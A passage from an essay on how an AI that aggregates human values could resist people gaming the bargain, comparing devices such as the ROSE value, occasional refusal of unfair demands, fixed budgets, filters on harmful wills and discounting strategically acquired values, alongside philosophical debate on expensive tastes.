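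Diffractor's first remedy was a disagreement point at which neither side would want to change what it was doing. This rules out threats that Ana would regret carrying out. She gains nothing by ruining Ben's crop, so they can settle on a disagreement point in which she leaves it alone and each keeps $1,000. Diffractor admits that there are usually many such points and no obvious way to choose among them. With more than two people, it is also unclear what a group could earn by itself, since that depends on whether everyone else cooperates.

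One commenter doubted that such threats are empty. If Ana can choose her policy in advance, she might choose to carry out the threat whenever talks fail, because that policy earns her more. The same commenter pointed out that the remedy gives people an extra reason to change their preferences before the bargain. If Ana comes to enjoy ruining the crop, even by only $20 worth, she would do it if talks failed. The fallback is then $1,020 for her and nothing for Ben. Not ruining the crop makes them $980 better off in total, which they split, so she gets $1,510, or $510 more than she would without the new preference.

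(Another suggestion in the comments was to use whatever really happens when bargaining breaks down. That is hard to find out if the parties always agree, so the AI would need a record of failed negotiations.)

Diffractor went on to propose the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". It gives Ana

$$\frac{T}{2}+\frac{E_A-E_B}{2}$$

where $E_A$ is the most Ana could extract if she moved first. To find it, the AI takes their joint income after her move and subtracts what Ben would earn if he then simply suited himself. $E_B$ is the same for Ben. If Ana leaves the machine off, she can extract 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000. If she turns it on, she can extract 1,000 − 0 = 1,000, because the damage lowers the joint income and Ben's own income by the same amount. The machine therefore gains her nothing.

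If using it gives her $20 worth of pleasure, $E_A$ rises to 1,020 and $E_B$ falls to 980, so she gets $1,020. In effect, Ben compensates her for the pleasure she gives up.

| Ana's monthly income | No machine | Machine, no wish to use it | Machine, enjoys using it by $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | $1,000 | $1,500 | $1,510 |
| Fallback that neither would change | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,510 |
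| ROSE value | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,020 |

Judged by her old values, then, Ana gains from a small taste for harm under all three rules, but under the ROSE value her payment depends on how much she would enjoy the harm, not on how much it would hurt Ben. Some people will still object to paying a sadist at all. Some commenters thought it reasonable, arguing that someone who could make themselves $10 better off by taking an action should get $10 for not taking it.

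The ROSE value does not stop every threat. Ana could build a machine that ruins the crop only when Ben refuses to plant what she wants. This would get her a better outcome, though the improvement is limited by what she gains when he gives in.

A commenter also worried that the ROSE value could hurt an honest baker. If the baker would otherwise have to throw the bread away, a customer can get it for a cent, even though the ingredients cost a dollar. To avoid this, the baker has to agree on a price before baking. An AI that settled everything in one late calculation could likewise ignore what people had given up by then.

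Applying the method to values is harder, because people can't always pay one another. Without money there can be several ROSE solutions, and Diffractor had not proved that there is always at least one. Diffractor suggested a second round of bargaining to choose among them, but a stubborn person could hold out in that round too. Every ROSE solution to an ordinary bargaining problem is at least as good for both sides as a coin toss in which the winner chooses any outcome the loser prefers to no deal. That limit on the winner would rule out hell, as long as failing to reach a deal would be tolerable.

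### Turning down unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to deal with people who demand too much. If someone demands more than a fair share, the other side accepts just rarely enough that the demand doesn't pay. Suppose Ana and Ben have 10 to divide and Ana considers 5 each fair. If Ben demands 7, she accepts with a probability just under 5/7. He then expects slightly less than

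$$\frac{5}{7}\times 7 = 5$$

so he would have done better to ask for 5. Ana expects about 2.1, less than the 3 she could have had by always giving in. About 29% of the value is lost on average whenever someone makes such a demand. If Ben demands 9, she accepts 56% of the time and the loss is 44%.

*Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022) presents the rule as a way to avoid a race to commit first. Each person commits to their own idea of a fair split, but small differences between those ideas rarely prevent a deal.

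Under the rule, sincere hardliners no longer gain from openly and obstinately demanding 60%. The earlier result, that this demand is an advantage until a fifth of the population has adopted it, assumed that flexible people always give in. If they instead accept the demand just under five times in six, an obstinate person averages slightly less than half against them and gets nothing from another obstinate person, so obstinacy is never an advantage, however rare it is.

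But people may honestly disagree about what is fair. Suppose Ben believes he deserves 6 because he did more of the work. A flat demand for 6 would fail about a sixth of the time, even though he isn't trying to exploit anyone. A commenter on Udell's essay describes a less wasteful outcome if both follow the rule. Each gets slightly less than the other considers fair for them, so Ben gets just under 5 and Ana just under 4. That wastes a tenth of the total. If each sincerely believed they deserved 7, they would get about 3 each and waste 40%.

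Another commenter thought that committing to a fair split is a way of trying to win the race, not of avoiding it. If Ben has already committed to a demand without looking at Ana's policy, her refusals can't change it, and both keep losing. The commenter also asked why Ana should stop at fairness if she can influence offers by refusing them. The reply was that an opponent who reasons as she does would copy her. If both insisted on 8 out of 10, each would end up with about 2.

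An AI running the bargain could apply the rule on everyone's behalf, so nobody would have to commit first. It would still need to decide what split is fair, and if it used the Nash solution, Ana could shift that split by changing her utilities. Once her hatred of compromise has made 60% the Nash solution, a demand for 60% counts as fair and the AI has no reason to refuse it. Refusal is also dangerous if the disagreement point is terrible. When Ana wanted Ben in hell, failing to reach a deal was worth −49.5 to him, and even an occasional refusal would have hurt him more than the whole budget could help him.

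### A fixed share to spend or trade

Instead of using a bargaining formula, the AI could give everyone an equal budget to spend or trade. Someone who wanted more would not get a larger budget. A utility monster sharing with Ana and Ben could buy only a third of everything. Clara, who became fanatical about the laboratory site, would have to spend her whole budget on it and leave the ordinary goods to Ben. According to Sobel's result, people who exaggerate under relative utilitarianism can end up close to this arrangement anyway, so the AI might as well start with equal budgets so that nobody needs to exaggerate.

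For decisions that affect everyone, the budget could consist of influence. Arbital's entry imagines a minority who want to protect animals and a majority who don't. It argues that the minority should have to use up some of their negotiating strength on this, since the programmers have no particular reason to favor their wishes over anyone else's. Limiting influence this way stops people from getting their way on everything by caring intensely about everything. But it is hard on sincere vegans, who have to use their influence to get what they regard as simple justice, while their neighbors use the same amount to get a bigger garden.

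Shared budgets also create an incentive to care less. Suppose protecting a forest takes 50 points of influence and ten people would each be willing to spend 20. Each could hope that the other nine will spend enough to protect it. If they did, someone who had sincerely lost interest in the forest could still walk in it and would have 20 points left for other things.

A movement could still grow strong by recruiting, because each convert brings a budget. Ana could also plan to spend her budget on something Ben can't bear, then charge him for a promise not to do it. A ban on harmful spending would prevent the worst cases, but the designers would have to decide whether an ugly statue next to Ben's house counts as harm. According to the comment under Arbital's entry, people who only want pleasant lives may all be able to have them, but many people also care about what happens in the rest of the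 world, so their wishes conflict however rich everyone becomes.

### Leaving out those who would ignore everyone else

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes a fallback in case the project's contributors reject the first extrapolation. It removes the parts of a person's extrapolated will that would ignore everyone else if given unchecked power, and it can keep the rest. Someone like Fred might then lose only his say about Steve.

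The entry calls the justification a kind of poetic justice. Someone who thinks it acceptable to override everyone else when they have the power can hardly complain when others use their power to exclude that attitude. Yudkowsky wanted to try including everyone first, and he wanted any filter to be the smallest that would exclude the attitude.

This strongly deters anyone thinking of adopting a wish to harm others, because the wish would bring no leverage if the AI found and removed it. But the filter has to be very accurate. Suppose it misses one in a hundred of the people who want hell, and those it misses make up 0.01% of the population. With random dictatorship as the disagreement point, they would regain the minority's earlier leverage if they wanted a hell 10,000 times as bad as heaven is good.

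It would also miss many extremists. Ana could hate compromising over animals and still care what happened to Ben. An insatiable person might want nearly everything but feel some concern for the people left with little. Even an inquisitor might pass if he sincerely believed that tormenting heretics would save their souls.

Sincere people would be judged on what they would do with a power they have never had and may not want, and some decent people might fail. The contributors also get a privileged role, since they decide whether the AI uses the filter at all, and Arbital suggests weighting them by how much they contributed. It defends this on the grounds that fairness doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built. People outside the project might see this role as a reason to join.

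The devices stop different things, and some of them could work together:

| Device | Refusing compromise | Wanting without limit | Wanting others harmed | Cost to sincere people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range normalization | Still pays | Stops utility monsters, but being hard to satisfy still pays | Can win everything if the AI first drops inefficient outcomes | People with much to fear lose weight |
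| Variance normalization | Pays against known opponents, not in an unknown crowd | Pays less than under range normalization | People who fear harm still lose weight | Weight depends on how the AI lists outcomes |
| Bounded utilities | Little effect | Stops fanaticism about vast outcomes | A floor removes most of the leverage | The AI ignores very large hopes and fears |
| Status quo if talks fail | Limited by what others already own | Can still pay | Depends on existing power to harm | People with little stay behind |
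| Equal shares if talks fail | Stopped for a single divisible resource | Stopped for a single divisible resource | Remains if people can use shares to harm | People with greater needs get no more |
| ROSE value | Conditional threats still pay something | Not designed for this | Pays only what the harm is worth to the person | Past costs can go unpaid |
| Occasional refusal | Stops excessive demands, not reshaped utilities | Little effect | Dangerous if no deal is terrible | Honest disagreements waste value |
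| Fixed budgets | Stopped for private goods | Stopped | Needs a ban on harmful spending | People pay for what they see as justice |
| Fallback extrapolation | Mostly remains | Mostly remains | Stopped if the filter is accurate | Some fail a test of imagined power |

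## Discounting values by how they were acquired

An AI could keep an efficient bargaining rule, such as the Nash solution, but discount some values before applying it. A value that someone adopted to gain leverage would count for less than the same value held for other reasons.

The simplest correction is to set a cut-off date, so that the AI uses people's values as they were before anyone expected the scheme. Commenters in the thread on *CEV-inspired models* suggested two subtler corrections. The AI could work out what people would have valued if they had believed it was using a rule under which no one gains by lying, such as random dictatorship, and then bargain over those values by an efficient method. Or it could remove from people's values only the effects of decisions they made because of how they expected those decisions to influence the bargain.

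### One person under each correction

Suppose Marta and Ben have to divide some land. Ben's utility is linear throughout, and Marta's changes over the years. (All the numbers here are invented.)

In 2030, the last year in which nobody expects an AI to divide the land, Marta wants some of it left wild, but each additional acre matters less to her than the one before. Her utility is the square root of the amount of wild land, an exponent of 1/2. In 2032 a drought wipes out the wildlife on small reserves but spares the large ones, so she comes to care more about having a lot of wild land, and her exponent rises to 2/3. In 2033 she hears about the AI and joins a movement that trains its members never to feel satisfied, because insatiable people will get more. At the movement's summer camp she comes to love a marsh, which raises her exponent to 3/4. The training raises it further, and by 2040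 it is 1, which makes her utility linear.

| Values the AI uses | Exponent | Marta's share |
|---|---|---|
| Her values in 2040 | 1 | 50% |
| Her values in 2030 | 1/2 | 33% |
| Her values if she had believed in random dictatorship | 2/3 | 40% |
| Her values in 2040 without the training | 3/4 | 43% |

The cut-off date removes the training, but also everything Marta learned from the drought. Extrapolation could restore some of that. If the AI told the Marta of 2030 what the drought would do to small reserves, she might well end up at 40%. But she didn't come to love the marsh by learning facts about it, and many changes that follow from illness, parenthood or friendship don't come from learning facts either. The AI could instead give each person their own cut-off date, the day they first heard of the scheme. Marta would then keep what she learned from the drought, but not her love of the marsh.

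If Marta had believed in random dictatorship, she would have had no reason to train, because that rule ignores how strongly people feel. She would have skipped the camp and still seen the drought. This correction is attractive because it seems to avoid the choice between a rule that people can game and a rule that misses compromises. The AI works out what values people would have formed if they had falsely believed it would use random dictatorship, then bargains efficiently over those values. It doesn't have to deceive anyone, because the false belief is only hypothetical.

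Having them believe that a random dictatorship is coming would replace one set of distortions with another, however. Random dictatorship rewards recruitment, so the movement in that imagined world would drop the training and send out missionaries, one of whom might convert Marta. People who thought that a stranger picked at random was about to rule everything might also become more fearful or more religious.

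Cancelling strategic influence gives Marta 43% only if the AI removes the effects of the training and nothing else. The commenter's proposal covers the effects of decisions that people made with the bargain in mind, including her decision to join the movement. She would never have seen the marsh if she hadn't joined, so on that reading the AI also removes her love of the marsh, and she gets 40%. She might reasonably object that she would love the marsh just as much if she had found it by accident.

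### Expensive tastes

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether how a person came to want something should affect what they get. Much of the argument concerns equality of welfare, the view that justice should make everyone equally well off. Ronald Dworkin objected to this view with the case of Louis, who deliberately cultivates expensive tastes. In Cohen's retelling (*On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, 1989), Louis comes to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare, so equality of welfare would require other people to pay for them.

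To use invented numbers, suppose Louis and Rosa share $90 a day, and each gets one unit of welfare from every dollar. They get $45 each. Louis then trains his palate until he needs two dollars for each unit. To make them equally well off again, the state has to give Louis $60 and Rosa $30, which leaves each with 30 units.

Louis has more money than before but less welfare. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, observes that choosing such tastes looks irrational at first, and that the debate had not explored why anyone would do it. A value bargain gives Marta a motive that Louis lacks, since she trains herself to be insatiable in order to get more of something she already wanted.

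Dworkin's own answer was to equalize people's resources instead of their welfare. In Dworkin (1981), *What Is Equality?*, Jack and Jill have equal resources, but Jack's ambitions are so grand that he will always regret not having more. Dworkin argues that nobody can say how much of Jack's regret is reasonable without first deciding what his fair share is. On this view, an AI could ignore Marta's history, because the strength of her wishes is not a reason to give her more land. The fixed budgets described earlier work similarly.

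Cohen thinks equalizing resources leaves out too much. He imagines a man who can move his arms more easily than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards unless he takes an expensive medicine. The man doesn't lack ability, so the case for giving him the medicine must rest on his welfare. Cohen would compensate people for disadvantages they couldn't have avoided and can't now overcome. On this view, Louis should pay for his tastes because he trained himself to have them. Paul should get a subsidy because he loves photography, can't afford it, and can't help hating the cheaper hobby of fishing. By the same test, Marta's training counts against her, but the drought doesn't.

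Thomas Scanlon doubted that the origin of an interest matters. He thought an intense interest gave a person the same claim on others whether it came from a deliberate decision or a series of chance encounters. Cohen replies with an example of two people who have the same expensive interest and can't get rid of it. The first took it up knowing what it would cost, while the second happened to acquire it. Cohen would help the unlucky second person as a matter of justice, but the first only out of charity.

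He later refined this view to focus on whether people are responsible for the fact that their taste is expensive, as *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (Knight, 2009) explains. Knight's example is Steve, who cultivated a taste for steak when a steak cost £2 and could not have foreseen that it would cost £10. Similarly, someone in a value bargain might already have been insatiable when an AI began to reward insatiability. That person gained an advantage by luck rather than by gaming the bargain, which is a reason to look at when and why people acquired extreme values instead of penalizing everyone who has them.

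Cohen was less sympathetic to people who want something because it is expensive. In his 1989 paper he says that a believer could ask for help building a costly monument, but not if the religion demands the monument because it is a burden to supply. Marta's training is closer to this case than to Steve's, since she took it up to affect how the land would be divided.

The revised view also excuses people who developed a taste because they judged it worthwhile, on the ground that giving it up would alienate them from something deep in themselves. Knight objects that nearly every taste people choose to acquire rests on some judgment of this kind, even if only the judgment that new drinks are worth trying. The excuse would therefore cover almost everyone, including Marta if she put herself through the training because she thought wild land was worth it. Dworkin, by contrast, had thought Louis's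 claim was weaker than that of someone who tries an expensive pleasure on a whim and gets hooked. As a compromise, Knight suggests that acting on one's values might reduce a person's responsibility by an amount that depends on how painful it would have been to act against them.

*Pluralist welfare egalitarianism and the expensive tastes objection* (2016) argues that appealing to responsibility can't rescue equality of welfare from the expensive tastes objection, at least for theories of justice that are sensitive to facts, and explores giving weight to efficiency as well as equality. Designers of an AI would have a similar reason to consider more than whether a filter is fair in principle, because a filter based on the right distinction can still do a lot of damage when it misapplies that distinction.

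### Mixed motives

Marta's history is unusually simple. In *Taste games*, the blogger dynomight describes one interpretation of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in which people like things when liking them benefits them. If there is much truth in that, few values have a single motive, and an AI would have to work out how much of almost everyone's values came from advantage and how much from affection.

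Sometimes there may be no correct way to discount a value by how it was acquired. Suppose Marta would have taken the training only if she expected it to get her more land and a friend was going too. Removing either reason would have kept her at home, so each accounts for the whole change. If either reason would have been enough on its own, removing the expected gain would have changed nothing, even though it was on her mind the entire time.

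The AI could cancel only part of what the training did. If it cancels half, Marta's exponent is 7/8 and she gets 47% of the land. Cohen defends a similar compromise in a dispute about effort. John Rawls thought that rewarding people for effort was impracticable, because nobody can separate admirable striving from the luck of being born with talents that make striving easier. Cohen replies that this difficulty hardly justifies giving no reward rather than a partial one. He also treats choice as a matter of degree, so the more people knew when they chose, the less they have to complain about. A member of the movement who had studied the Nash formula would then face a bigger discount than one who had vaguely heard that strong feelings might help.

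### Values that parents chose

Marta's daughter Lena grows up at the camps. She has linear utility from the start and has never heard of the AI. Cohen says that people usually don't choose their religion any more than they choose their language, since they get both from their upbringing, and that a convinced believer can't be said to choose to keep believing. By his standard, nobody can blame Lena for wanting so much land.

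But if the AI counts Lena's values in full, the filter has a large gap. In a bargain with Ben, Marta would get about a third of the land, while Lena would get half. Parents who expected the AI to discount their own values could still pass the advantage on to their children, who would hold those values sincerely.

Cancelling strategic influence closes this gap because it depends on what caused a person's values, whether or not that person is to blame. Someone in the thread on *CEV-inspired models* asked how far back the AI would have to go. The reply was that it would have to go back far enough to understand how the expected benefit of having certain values shaped people's current values. For Lena, that means going back to Marta or to the movement's founders. The toughness that evolution or centuries of haggling may have bred into people would stay, since nobody acquired it with an AI in mind.

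The AI can't work out what Lena should want instead by going back to Marta, because Lena has no earlier values to restore. It could let Lena's own values decide what happens on her land, but give her only the share that a child from an ordinary home would have won. She would then at least be represented by values she actually holds. But she would still get less than a neighbor with identical feelings whose parents weren't seeking leverage, even though she has done nothing that the neighbor hasn't.

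Participants in the thread met the same difficulty when they discussed money. One responded to the worry that bargaining favors the rich by saying that his wealth came from saving, which had let others invest what he earned. Another replied that people also get rich by inheritance, lotteries and robbery, and that judging people by their bargaining power treats all of these the same.

### Sincere fanatics

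None of these corrections would reduce the leverage of people who would have been fanatics anyway, such as those who already believed in 2030 that heretics deserve torment.

The corrections can even help such people, by undoing the changes in anyone who adopted more extreme values in response to them. Suppose a moderate with Marta's old values becomes insatiable in self-defense against a sincere zealot, and so gets half the land instead of a third. An AI that cancelled this change as strategic would give the zealot two-thirds again.

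To limit the influence of sincere fanatics, the designers would have to consider what people want as well as why they want it. Cohen accepts an objection he finds in Rawls, that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others, or in subjecting them to a lesser liberty, should not count equally with other satisfactions. That would exclude a wish for others to suffer in hell, however someone came to have it, but it would not limit a zealot who only wants land.

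### Counting the mistakes

Any real filter would make errors, and the people it wrongly flagged could easily outnumber the strategists it was meant to catch. Suppose that 1% of a million people adopted their values strategically, and that the filter catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9,000 strategists and 49,500 other people.

| | Strategic | Sincere |
|---|---|---|
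| Discounted | 9,000 | 49,500 |
| Left alone | 1,000 | 940,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 |

Only about 15% of the people whose values the AI discounts are strategists. Without the filter, the AI would treat 10,000 people wrongly by letting them benefit from values they adopted to win. With the filter, it treats 50,500 people wrongly, nearly all of them sincere. For at least half of the flagged people to be strategists, the AI could wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of sincere people.

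The result depends heavily on how common strategists are. If they made up 30% of the population, the same filter would discount 270,000 of them and 35,000 sincere people. So a filter makes more sense against a mass movement than against a few opportunists. The AI could also discount people less when it is less sure they are strategists. If a flagged person had a 15% chance of being one, the AI might remove 15% of their extra influence instead of all of it, though the actual strategists would then keep most of what they gained.

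These errors would also be systematic. Sincere people would be most likely to look like strategists if they changed their minds after the scheme became public, moved toward a strong position, and did so alongside others. Many religious converts and political activists fit that description.

### Whether announcing the filter would deter anyone

If people know about the filter in advance, fewer of them should try to beat it. By Marta's old square-root values, getting half the land instead of a third is a gain of 0.13. If there is a 90% chance that the AI will put her back at a third, her expected gain drops to 0.013. Suppose that years of never feeling satisfied would cost her the equivalent of 0.05. The training is then worth it without the filter and a waste of effort with it. (A founder who leaves the training to others bears none of that cost and would be harder to put off.)

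Deterrence can make the filter worth having after all. Suppose 10% of the population would have become strategists without a filter, and announcing one reduces this to 1%. There would then be 50,500 mistakes with the filter, compared with 100,000 without it. But the filter would be hard to defend in public, because the 49,500 sincere people who lost influence could all come forward, while nobody could identify the 90,000 people it had deterred. The better the filter deterred strategists, the larger the proportion of sincere people among those it flagged.

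The AI could deter people more strongly by giving those it flags a smaller share than their old values would have won, but in the example about 85% of the people it punished would be innocent.

A cut-off date in the past should deter everyone from adopting extreme values for leverage, since nothing people do now can change what they wanted then. But this works only if they believe the AI will keep to that date. By 2040 many people may object to being governed by the wishes of their younger selves. Marta's movement would campaign for a date just after its biggest recruiting drive, which would be another fight over the AI's starting conditions.

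People could also respond to an announcement by being subtler. Marta might skip the training and spend her summers at the marsh, expecting this to change her values. Cancelling strategic influence would still work if the AI knew why she went. It would be harder if a friend in the movement invited her and kept his reason to himself, because then only the friend would be acting strategically. And some people would learn from the announcement itself that strong values were worth having.

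### What the AI would have to know

Even if the AI could read minds accurately in 2040, it would have to reconstruct what Marta wanted in 2030 from her memories, letters and purchases, and people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. The reconstruction would be cruder for people who left few records. A strict cut-off date would also exclude young people. Yudkowsky published his proposal in 2004, so a date before anyone had heard of the idea would fall before everyone now under 22 was born. Hardly anybody can have changed their values because of that essay, so a later date would probably do little harm, but somebody would have to decide how widely people could already expect such an AI by that date.

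Working out what people would have valued under a different belief is far harder. If everyone had believed in random dictatorship since 2030, they would have joined different groups, met different people and had different children. Lena might not exist in that world, so the AI would have no values of hers to include in the bargain. The AI could instead imagine changing one person's belief at a time, but Marta's friends would still join the movement, and she might join with them for the company.

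To cancel out strategic influence, the AI would ask how Marta's values would differ if she had expected the same treatment regardless of what she valued. This doesn't require an alternative history of the world, but the AI would have to trace the influence of that expectation through decades of her thoughts, including ones she never put into words, and through the minds of her parents and friends.

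The designers would also need to know how often the AI got this wrong. They can only get a figure such as 5% by testing the AI on people whose motives are already known. Researchers could pay some volunteers to acquire a taste, let others pick it up by chance, and see whether the AI could tell them apart. A few months of paid practice would probably leave clearer traces than a childhood like Lena's, so a filter that passed this test could still fail in the cases most likely to come up in practice.
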